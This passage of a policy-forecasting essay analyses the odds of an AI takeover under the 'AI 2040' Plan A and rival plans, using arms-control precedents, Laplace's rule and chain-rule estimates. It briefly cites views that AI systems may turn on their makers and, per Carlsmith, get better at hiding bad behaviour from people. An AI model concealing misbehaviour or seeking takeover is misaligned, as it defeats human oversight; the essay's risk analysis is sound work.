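The race contributes 8 percentage points to this total and Plan A a little less than 6. The race contributes more because it is four times as likely, even though Plan A is nearly three times as safe. Making a race less dangerous would therefore also help. Raising the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race from 25 to 35 percent would add 3.2 points, about as much as moving 7 points of probability from the race to Plan A.

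Suppose Plan A becomes 12 percentage points more likely and the race 12 points less likely. Twelve points is the gap between the authors' lowest and highest estimates for Plan A. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.12 × (0.72 − 0.25), or about 5.6 points. If the 12 points came from Plan C instead of the race, the gain would be 3.8 points, and if they came from Plan B, it would be 2.6.

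The benefit of moving probability from a race to Plan A depends heavily on how dangerous the race would be. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt give the race almost the same probability, but it contributes 3 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover and about 15 to Greenblatt's. If each puts Plan A's chance of avoiding a takeover between 70 and 81 percent, moving 12 points from the race to Plan A raises Kokotajlo's overall estimate by 7 to 9 points and Greenblatt's by only 2 to 3. Someone who shares Greenblatt's view might still want a deal, but would probably have to rely more on the risk of war or dictatorship to argue for it.

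The calculation is less precise than the decimals suggest, because Lifland gives medians and the formula requires averages, which can be far apart. If there were five equally likely ways of carrying out Plan A, with chances of avoiding a takeover of 80, 75, 72, 30 and 10 percent, the median would be 72 percent but the average only 53. With that average, the gain from the 12-point move would fall from 5.6 points to 3.4. A few badly botched versions are enough to cause this, and governments could plausibly botch something so complicated.

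The deal may also not account for the whole gap between 72 and 25 percent. Governments are probably more likely to attempt Plan A if their leaders are competent, or if an accident has frightened them in time. Such futures might go better than average even without a deal. If Lifland's estimates partly reflect those favourable circumstances, persuading a reluctant and disorganised government to attempt Plan A would help less than the formula implies.

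### What "Other" leaves undetermined

The forecaster in the example still assigns 20 percent to futures outside the five plans. The overall chance of avoiding a takeover would stay at 31.5 percent if all of those futures ended in one, and would be 51.5 percent if none did. Under less extreme assumptions, it would be about 36 percent if the other futures are as dangerous as a race and 46 percent if they are as safe as Plan A. This uncertainty is larger than the gain from moving 12 points to Plan A.

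The size of the "Other" category is also unclear. The lowest odds for the five named plans add up to 54 percent and the highest to 125 percent, so no author can hold the highest figure for every plan. Larsen gives the race 50 percent. His odds for the other four plans must add up to at least 29 percent, which leaves at most 21 percent for "Other". Lifland gives the race 25 percent and could have anywhere from 0 to 46 percent left for "Other".

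"Other" includes both very cautious and very reckless futures. One of them is Plan S, which Lifland puts first among the plans that might compete with Plan A. In an online discussion of the announcement, the AI Futures Project describes Plan S as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The team prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to break down within a decade or so. Safety research would also have less to work with while AI capabilities stood still, so the next race would start with less progress on safety. Kokotajlo says evidence that deals can last for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

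"Other" presumably also includes Plan E, the team's name for a race in which companies spend less than 1 percent of their resources on safety. Governments might do something else altogether. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the team had overlooked a government takeover of the AI companies. Plan B does merge the big American projects under the president, but the table has no row for a takeover without a campaign against China. The team could remove much of the doubt about "Other" by giving Plan S its own odds and outcome estimates, although Plan S's supporters and the team would probably disagree about the numbers.

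Some futures would be hard to assign to a single row. If the United States regulated its own companies and China then matched the rules, as Kokotajlo now hopes, events would begin as Plan C+ and end close to Plan A. Kokotajlo also says that Plans B, C and D can each serve as the fallback when negotiations fail. If China refused an American offer and a race followed, that might count as an attempt at Plan A or as Plan D. Unless all five authors classified these cases the same way, some of the disagreement in the last column may come from different definitions.

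### Why there are two ranges for Plan A

80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", while the supplement gives 3 to 15 percent. The broader wording could explain the difference. Lifland's definition of Plan A requires a verified slowdown and total research transparency, with companies publishing almost everything about how they train frontier models. Kokotajlo thinks this transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan. A deal with inspections but secret research would not meet Lifland's definition but might still be "something like" Plan A. The same may be true of a treaty that restricts the supply of computing power but leaves researchers freer to improve algorithms, which one participant in the online discussion favours.

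A rough check casts some doubt on this explanation. If every strict Plan A also counts as "something like" Plan A, dividing the strict probability by the broader one gives the chance that a broadly similar deal would meet the strict definition. The low ends of the ranges give 3/5, or 60 percent, and the high ends give 15/20, or 75 percent. That seems high when one requirement is the least likely part of an unlikely plan. Perhaps the authors expect governments that accept inspections to accept transparency too, or perhaps "something like it" covers very little beyond Plan A. The ends of the two ranges may also come from different people, which would make the division less meaningful.

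A later deadline would also raise the probability, but neither range has a stated deadline. The early-2029 start applies to Lifland's separate estimates of how the plans would turn out, so it isn't clear whether an agreement in 2034 would count towards either range. Timing could matter a lot, because Kokotajlo gives an even chance that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. In that case, the 2029 deal would come after the automation it was meant to pre-empt.

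Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo revised his estimate of adoption, which may also explain some of the gap. He gave the interview in July, the team was still updating its supplements in late September, and Hamamoto checked his figures in October. The gap makes little difference to the overall calculation. Raising the top of the range from 15 to 20 percent, with the extra 5 points taken from the race, would add about 2.4 points to the chance of avoiding a takeover.

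### The risk that remains with a deal

Kokotajlo's estimate of a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe given Plan A is harder to reconcile with the supplement. He compares the plan to Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six risk, or about 17 percent. But Lifland's 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover leaves a 28 percent chance of one, and even the most optimistic individual estimate in the supplement, 81 percent, leaves 19 percent. If Kokotajlo's own estimate is among the supplement's estimates, he thinks a takeover is more likely than a total catastrophe.

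That is possible, because the events differ. An AI takeover might leave most people alive, and Kokotajlo may not count that as total catastrophe. But a nuclear war could be a total catastrophe without any takeover, which would push the figures the opposite way.

Lifland and Kokotajlo may also be estimating risk under different conditions. Lifland's estimate starts from an *attempt* at the plan, and some attempts will fail. Kokotajlo may have been thinking of a plan that governments carry through. Suppose that governments carry through 78 percent of attempts, with a 15 percent risk, while the other 22 percent collapse into a race with the 75 percent risk that Lifland gives for Plan D. The overall risk is then 0.78 × 0.15 + 0.22 × 0.75, or about 28 percent, which matches Lifland's figure. The 78 percent is simply the share that makes the two estimates agree, but it isn't absurd, so the estimates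 may not conflict.

Kokotajlo thinks the plan's most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly believe it is safe, especially in the first years. This could happen while the deal is working as intended. His next concern is that the deal breaks down, for example because of a war over Taiwan, and the AI race resumes.

The difference between attempting a plan and carrying it through also affects the total-probability calculation. The authors' odds are for Plan A *happening*, while Lifland's 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover assumes that someone *attempts* it. If "happening" means that governments keep the deal going long enough, that chance might be nearer 85 percent, and the 12-point move would add 7.2 points to the total instead of 5.6. Attempts that collapsed would then have to count under another plan.

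### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote its proposal as a story partly to test it, a practice the team calls scenario scrutiny. According to Hamamoto, the team believes most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. The writer has to decide who acts, what they know at the time and how their rivals respond. If the writer can't find a believable next step, the plan probably has a gap there.

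Kokotajlo warns that computing power would accumulate under a deal that slowed research but let companies keep building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and go faster than if nobody had made a deal. To prevent this, the team added the principle that the parties must be able to destroy data centres built after the deal.

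A plan that survives this kind of test deserves more trust than one that nobody has written out. Suppose that half of all reasonable-looking plans have a fatal flaw and that writing the scenario exposes 60 percent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 plans, the 50 sound ones pass, and so do 20 of the flawed ones. A plan that passes then has a 50 in 70 chance of being sound, or about 71 percent. The true figures are unknown, and writing the scenario may expose fewer of the flawed plans when authors test their own, since they can overlook the same problem twice.

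This improvement concerns whether the plan would work if governments adopted it. A coherent story is very weak evidence that they will adopt it, because the writer needs to find only one believable path to success, however many other paths lead elsewhere. The same team wrote a coherent story about a race in *AI 2027*, and the two stories can't both come true. Passing the test may justify the announcement's claim that Plan A is "plausible enough to aim for", but a plan with a 3 percent chance could also fit that description.

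Because the story assumes that America acts wisely, scenario scrutiny doesn't test whether the US government would stay committed to the plan under pressure for a decade. American politics may well be where the plan is most likely to fail.

Scenario scrutiny also cannot show that Plan A is better than Plan S, because the team did not test them equally. In the online discussion, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the stories for the other plans are less detailed and end without a definite outcome. A full-length scenario for Plan S might reveal fatal problems, or ways round the problems that led the team to reject it.

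Outsiders can extend the test by challenging particular steps. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found the story's economic growth of about 50 percent in 2032 hard to take seriously. The deal doesn't depend on that figure, but the payments to people who lose their jobs do depend on a very rich economy. His objection therefore matters more for whether voters would keep supporting the deal than for whether China would sign it.

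### Which parts are recommendations

To judge Plan A, readers need to know which parts of the story the team wants and which it expects. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, told him this was hard to tell. A story meant to be both hopeful and realistic leaves out some futures because its writers dislike them and others because they think them impossible, and readers can't see which reason applied. For example, the team might have chosen 2040 because they thought it was the best date for superintelligence, or because a longer slowdown seemed politically hopeless.

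Kokotajlo partly accepted the criticism. He said he felt "a bit bad" about it, and that the team had noticed the problem before publication but could have been clearer. A supplement, *Plan A assumptions*, sets out the main recommendations. He said readers should by default treat everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed those recommendations.

This rule settles many cases, but some details mix recommendation and prediction. In the story, the American government pays each adult citizen $45,000 in 2032 from fees on computing power and robots, while people abroad receive $1,200 on average. The team recommends paying both groups, but the size of the gap reflects its prediction of what American politics would allow. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

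The rule doesn't show how far the recommendations are compromises. Kokotajlo says the team considered only measures it could imagine politicians taking, and chose the best of those. He says a ten-year slowdown is a round number not far from the best length in the team's modelling. He would extend it if safety research went badly or the deal looked stable, and shorten it if the deal seemed about to fail. Readers are therefore mistaken to treat the date in the title as a firm recommendation, though the team could have prevented this with a different title.

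The objection is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it weakens the odds less, because the table uses Lifland's definitions of the plans and not the whole story. Under Kokotajlo's rule, a forecaster can define the event by the main recommendations and then estimate how likely the predictions are if the event happens. If the two countries adopted the plan and the economy grew by 5 percent instead of 50, Plan A would still have happened, but the growth prediction would have been wrong. If they slowed down but kept their research secret, Plan A would not have happened by Lifland's definition, even if everything went well.

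China's acceptance is an exception. Under Kokotajlo's rule it is a prediction, because the recommendations are addressed to Washington, but there is no deal without it, so the 3 to 15 percent has to cover China's acceptance as well as the American offer. If the United States never makes the offer, nobody will find out whether the team was right about China, and most of its predictions for the 2030s will also go untested. Readers can still check the chapters on 2027 and 2028, which come before any deal, although Kokotajlo already expects AI to advance somewhat faster than they describe.

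## Estimating the chance of an agreement from historical precedents

*AI 2040* gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. One way to check this estimate is to ask how often rivals have reached comparable agreements before. Planners use a similar method when they predict the cost of a new railway or dam from the cost of earlier ones. The method works less well for treaties, because there are few comparable cases and, on a strict definition, no successes.

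### Choosing a class, counting and adjusting

Reference-class forecasting builds on work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017). They argued that planners go wrong by taking an "inside view", studying the parts of their own project and ignoring how similar projects turned out. Reference-class forecasting makes planners start from the "outside view", the record of those similar projects.

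Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes three steps for forecasting a project's outcome in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. They then count how those projects turned out. Finally, they compare the new project with the class and adjust the estimate. Suppose 10 out of 30 earlier railway lines went at least 50% over budget. A planner would start with a one in three chance of an overrun that large, and might raise it if the new line needed unusually long tunnels.

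Any adjustment needs a reason, because the method otherwise assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than its class. The class also has to be reasonably large. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a Canadian inquiry into a hydroelectric dam, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that the class should include both failures and successes, and concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes. A verified slowdown of AI may be such an outcome.

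### When nothing has succeeded yet

If none of five attempts succeeded, the raw frequency is zero, but five failures don't show that success is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to handle this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, r, and that before any attempts every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next attempt fails after n failures:

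P(next fails | n failures) = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

That leaves 1/(n + 2) for success. If s of the n attempts had succeeded, the same reasoning would give Laplace's rule of succession:

P(next succeeds) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, which gives extra weight to values of r near 0 and 1. It suits a forecaster who suspects that attempts of this kind either nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, but doesn't know which. The formula becomes (s + 0.5)/(n + 1).

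A forecaster can also treat each year as a trial. On Laplace's assumption, after n years without an agreement, the chance of another m years without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For 80 past years and 10 future ones, that is 81/91, or 89 percent, so the chance of an agreement within those 10 years is 11 percent.

| Record | Chance of success | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in 5 attempts | On the next attempt | 14% | 8% |
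| None in 20 attempts | On the next attempt | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| None in 80 years | In the next 10 years | 11% | 6% |

With no record, both formulas give 50 percent. In effect, Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and Jeffreys adds half of each. These additions strongly affect the estimate when the real record has only five entries. Someone who thought in advance that rivals would accept such a proposal one time in ten could instead add 0.1 of a success and 0.9 of a failure. Five real failures would then give an estimate of 1.7 percent, compared with 14 percent under Laplace's formula.

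### What counts as a trial

The 80 years start in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Counting years estimates the chance that an agreement happens at all, allowing for the possibility that nobody proposes one, while counting attempts estimates the chance that a serious proposal succeeds. The authors' estimate of 5 to 20 percent also depends on whether the United States makes an offer, so the 11 and 6 percent from the yearly count are the fairer comparison. Both fall within the authors' range, but this is weak support because other reasonable counts give very different answers.

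The unit of time makes little difference to the estimate. Eight decades without a success give a 10 percent chance of one in the next decade, and counting the same period as 960 months gives 11 percent. The starting date matters much more. If the count begins in 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, only three years have passed without a deal, and Laplace's rule gives a 71 percent chance of one in the next ten. That figure is not credible, because with such a short record it comes almost entirely from the assumption that a deal in any given year was as likely as not.

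Counting attempts also involves choices. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) discusses several negotiations where a limit on arms would have required inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit their armies and air forces. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, and failed again in their first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983. Their second round led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. After the Gulf War, the United States and Iraq never agreed on inspections.

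If we add the Baruch Plan, there is one success in six attempts, which gives 25 percent by Laplace's rule and 21 percent by Jeffreys'. A forecaster who treats the two rounds of missile talks as one negotiation has one success in five, which gives 29 and 25 percent. Another might leave out the missile talks because they covered only part of each side's arsenal, which leaves no successes in four and gives 17 and 10 percent. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to test a theory, so they are not a random sample of proposals.

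In a broader class of precedents, agreements are almost routine. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly seven per decade. At that rate, the world will almost certainly see another in the next ten years. But the class includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, neither of which is much like Plan A. Far fewer agreements require verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds over a dozen nuclear agreements that do, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since 1945: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

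Every event belongs to many classes, success is more common in some than in others, and the data alone don't determine which class a forecaster should use. This is called the reference-class problem. For AI governance, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists precedents that include the international civil aviation body, the physics laboratory CERN, financial standard-setters and several weapons treaties. With so many to choose from, a forecaster who searches long enough can probably find support for any probability. It helps to choose several classes before counting successes and to publish the full range of results.

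### Six precedents compared

With so few cases, the details of each are more informative than the overall frequency. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) group the reasons that attempts at arms control succeed or fail under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrible people think a weapon is, relative to its military value. Feasibility covers the social and political conditions for a ban. The table describes five proposed or actual agreements between states and one case of scientists restraining themselves.

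| Precedent | Time to agreement | Verification | Who gave up what | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement | International control of dangerous plants, with inspections | America would have given up its bombs once controls were in place, and the Soviet Union its chance to build one | Never tested |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly 7 years from a UN resolution calling for it | International inspectors check civil nuclear material in states without bombs | Other states renounced the bomb; five powers kept theirs and promised to pursue disarmament | Most members complied; Iraq and Libya cheated, and North Korea withdrew |
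| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | About 4 years from a British proposal | None | All members renounced biological weapons | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | About 7 years, with a break | On-site inspections | Both sides gave up a class of missiles; the Soviets destroyed about twice as many | Good at first; America accused Russia of cheating in 2014 and left in 2019 |
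| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 years from a framework convention, 13 from the first scientific warning | Countries report their own figures | Producers phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, rich countries first | High, with some illegal production in China |
| Pause on some gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | Months | None | Biologists postponed experiments they thought risky | No known breach |

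In Plan A, the president proposes a deal and China accepts it the same year. Only the biologists moved that quickly, and they were agreeing to postpone some experiments until a conference a few months later. The second round of INF talks took two years, even though the two sides had already negotiated for three.

Verification is where Coe and Vaynman's work is most useful. They start from a puzzle. If rivals fear that the other side will cheat, they could simply allow enough inspections to catch cheating, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Yet they rarely do. The explanation is that inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it learned. If t is the degree of openness, there has to be some value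 that satisfies

t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

where t_min is the least openness that deters cheating and t_max is the most that is safe. If openness exposed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting cheating was.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could be verified without inspectors because battleships took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory making airliners could soon switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have tracked what the factories made, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed monitoring a single production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned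 type without revealing how other missiles worked.

Like battleships, large AI data centres are hard to hide. 80,000 Hours reports the AI Futures Project's view that they hold about 99 percent of the relevant computing power and that their owners could declare them. But like aircraft, the chips inside have more than one use. They can serve customers or train a new model, and nobody can reliably tell which from outside. A slowdown would therefore need something like the INF sensor, able to confirm what the chips are doing without exposing the model. The project expects such hardware to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. It will be harder to persuade two intelligence services that the device reveals no more than it should. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find arms control easier with one another, which doesn't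 help in China's case.

Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would leave inspectors with fewer secrets to steal but end the United States' lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and thinks it is part of why China might accept. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet Union blocked that plan because it feared losing its own chance at the bomb. Plan A, by contrast, would let China catch up, so the difficulty would be getting the United States to give up its lead.

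The leading powers in the table mostly avoided that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their weapons, and Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Cold War arms control also helped the superpowers contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might well like a deal that keeps everyone else behind. But Plan A is meant to let other countries and companies reach the frontier, so it lacks one of the motives that helped earlier agreements.

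The Montreal Protocol is encouraging because countries gave up profitable chemicals before the worst effects arrived. However, those chemicals were a small part of the economy, and industry could develop substitutes. Frontier AI is worth far more and has no substitute. Biological weapons were also easier to renounce than frontier AI would be, because many officers doubted their military value.

A slowdown meant to end would also be unusual. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None of the agreements sets specific conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and most only have rules for how a member can leave. Plan A's governments would have to decide together when AI was safe enough to resume, with little precedent to guide them.

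The compliance column may be too favourable as well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations, because it wants to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long cheating can go unnoticed without verification. But the United States eventually left the INF Treaty over Russian violations, so this reluctance has limits. With AI, even a short delay could matter, because a cheating country might gain a decisive lead within months.

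### When rivals sign, and whether it helps

Vaynman also theorizes that rivals become more likely to sign an agreement when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure of its intentions. If each side is certain that the other would cheat, neither bothers to negotiate. A new leader or a domestic crisis makes cooperation seem possible, and the sides may then risk an agreement with strict monitoring, even without evidence that the new leader is friendlier. On this account, a change of president in 2029 could help Plan A even if nobody in Beijing knew what to expect from the winner.

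Signing a treaty doesn't guarantee that it works. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a systematic review of what treaties achieved. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. About 82 gave enough detail to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues showed no measurable effect overall.

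In those other fields, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Transparency and oversight made no measurable difference. This suggests that openness alone may not sustain a slowdown, though Plan A also includes a threat to destroy data centres if the deal collapses. Smaller negotiating groups tended to do better, which favours starting with two countries.

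But the review left out bilateral treaties, including the INF Treaty and the main Soviet-American agreements on long-range missiles, which are among the closest precedents for a US-China deal. A lack of measurable effect may also reflect a lack of good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The results are a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work by default, but they don't provide a failure rate for one.

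### Technologies that states and companies left alone

States have also held back from developing or using technologies without signing an agreement. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas also notes that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

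The nuclear programmes are especially useful because we know roughly how many there were. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so about 70 percent of the programmes on Maas's count never produced a bomb. But all five permanent members of the UN Security Council built one. If we restrict the class to those five, there are no cases of restraint, and Laplace's rule gives restraint a 14 percent chance. The smaller class is a closer match for AI because the United States and China have more in common with that group than with Sweden or Brazil, which both gave up their nuclear ambitions.

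AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for cases where people held back from a technology despite a strong incentive to pursue it. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, introduces three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger, on geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that these vaccine trials would have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. The same page lists about a dozen other plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including human genetic engineering.

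These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They can't be used to estimate how often restraint happens, because AI Impacts was looking for examples of it. In the three cases it studied, restraint came mainly from public opposition, scientific taboos and ethics boards, and did not require a bargain between rivals. Similar pressures could slow AI without producing anything that counts as Plan A. Maas thinks these pressures would be weaker for AI, which makes money at every stage of development and has no single institution in charge of it.

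### Missing failures and forgotten restraint

Historical precedents can make agreement look more likely than it is, because failed proposals are harder to find than signed treaties. A treaty leaves a text, a signing ceremony and often a staff, while a proposal abandoned inside a foreign ministry may leave only a memo. Suppose that rivals made 40 serious proposals and signed 8, a success rate of 20 percent. If historians know about all 8 treaties but only 12 of the 32 failures, the success rate will appear to be 8 in 20, or 40 percent. Missing failures also inflate the estimate when no attempt has succeeded. If there were ten failed attempts and we know of only five, Laplace's rule gives 14 percent instead of 8.

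Maas describes a bias that works in the other direction. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that collapsed, while abandoned projects end up in footnotes. Historians may also assume that a technology nobody pursued would never have worked, when officials stopped because of cost or danger. Forgetting these cases of restraint makes people look more reckless than they were. A forecast of a signed deal should take more account of the failed negotiations missing from the record, because their absence makes negotiation look more successful than it was. The forgotten cases of restraint matter more for whether AI might slow down in some other way.

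Successful agreements have also seemed unlikely beforehand. Before 1987, the superpowers had never eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles or let each other's inspectors into such sensitive sites. Vaynman describes a meeting that September where officials advising President Reagan were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The two countries signed the INF Treaty less than three months later. A forecaster who gave every unprecedented agreement a zero chance would have been wrong about this treaty and the Montreal Protocol, but right about the Baruch Plan and many other proposals that few people now remember. Past surprises are therefore a good reason to assign a probability above zero, but they don't justify a high one.

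### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Kokotajlo thinks AI is more dangerous to its owners than nuclear weapons are to theirs, partly because he considers it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on their makers under current conditions. He also points out that a president can't use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in a domestic power struggle. Generals, legislators and ordinary citizens would therefore have reasons to want limits even if they trusted China no more than before.

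If he is right, the nuclear record makes a deal look less likely than it is. But his argument depends on leaders believing in these dangers before they sign. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities by the time governments discussed controlling them, and that future technologies may give no such warning. AI might give such a warning in time, but a forecaster can't assume that it will, or that governments would respond by cooperating.

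Kokotajlo would run an agreement more like the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side settling problems as they arise. This might be much faster than the negotiations in the table. However, Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, so both governments already knew they had a common enemy. No comparable event has yet united the United States and China against the dangers of AI.

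On a more optimistic reading, the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working, and the arguments against an AI deal today are no stronger than those against limiting nuclear weapons in the late 1940s. The United States and China are also further from a cold war than the United States and the Soviet Union were then. If this reading is right, Laplace's rule would understate the chances of a second attempt, because it counts a near miss as a plain failure. The historical evidence only partly supports this reading. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's conclusion, from their study of the period from 1944 to 1951, that radical schemes can win broad support, but that this support "can be tenuous and cynical".

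Even on the hopeful reading, controls could come too late. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts that the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 and that the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took another eleven years. If an American offer failed in 2029 and diplomacy then moved at the same pace, the first partial controls would arrive in 2040, the year in which Plan A aims to be ready for superintelligence.

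## Estimating the chance of an agreement step by step

There are too few comparable agreements in history to base an estimate on, so a forecaster needs another method. One is to list the steps that must succeed before a verified slowdown can happen, estimate the chance of each, and multiply the estimates. Readers can then see which steps the forecaster doubts. The method is easy to misuse, though, because each estimate has to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded.

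### Six steps and what links them

For the United States and China to slow AI development together, their leaders have to see the danger while there is still time to act. Both governments then have to prefer a deal to racing, find terms they can live with, and accept the inspections. The deal has to take effect, either through ratification or as an executive agreement that needs no Senate vote. Finally, it has to hold for long enough to be worth having. If S₁ to S₆ stand for success at each step, the chance that all six succeed is:

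P(S₁ and … and S₆) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(S₆ | S₁ and … and S₅)

This is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The fifth factor, for example, is the chance that a deal takes effect given that both governments have become alarmed about AI, chosen a deal over a race, settled the terms and agreed to admit each other's inspectors. This is different from the chance that today's Senate would approve an arms treaty with China, because senators would by then probably have lived through events that today's senators have not.

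Suppose each of the six steps has a 60 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of a deal is 0.6⁶, or 4.7 percent. Schwartz and Sober describe a similar problem in law in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, where a plaintiff must prove a breach of duty, causation and damages. If the plaintiff proves each with a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole claim is only 0.216, and evidence theorists have puzzled for decades over whether that plaintiff should win.

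The steps towards a deal are unlikely to be independent, because political will affects all of them. Suppose that in half of all possible futures both countries have strong political will, and each step has a 90 percent chance. In the other half their will is weak, and each step has a 30 percent chance. Each step still has a 60 percent chance on average, but the chance of a deal is now:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27

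That is nearly six times the figure for independent steps. The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Leaders are three times as likely to see the danger in time when political will is strong, so if they do see it, the chance of strong political will rises from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of the next step is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75 percent. Each further success is more evidence of strong political will.

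| Step | Chance across all futures | Chance if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders see the danger in time | 60% | 60% |
| Both governments prefer a deal to racing | 60% | 75% |
| They find terms | 60% | 84% |
| They accept verification | 60% | 88% |
| The deal takes effect | 60% | 89% |
| It holds | 60% | 90% |

A forecaster who multiplied the middle column would be right about every step taken alone and badly wrong about the deal.

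An accident might create strong political will. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith suggests that a frightening enough AI failure could lead to globally coordinated bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. But he warns against relying on this. More capable systems will be better at predicting which bad behaviour people would catch, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Governments may also fail to act on the warnings they get. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem remains unsolved.

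Something that makes one step more likely can also make another less likely. Strict terms are harder to negotiate, but they may make a deal more durable. Suppose negotiators are equally likely to pursue loose or strict terms. Loose terms have a 90 percent chance of agreement and a 30 percent chance of lasting, while strict terms have a 30 percent chance of agreement and a 90 percent chance of lasting. Each step averages 60 percent, so a forecaster who assumed independence would put the chance of both succeeding at 36 percent, when the correct figure is 27 percent. Similarly, leaders who grasp how dangerous AI is may also grasp how powerful it is, and some of them may become keener to race.

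### More than one route

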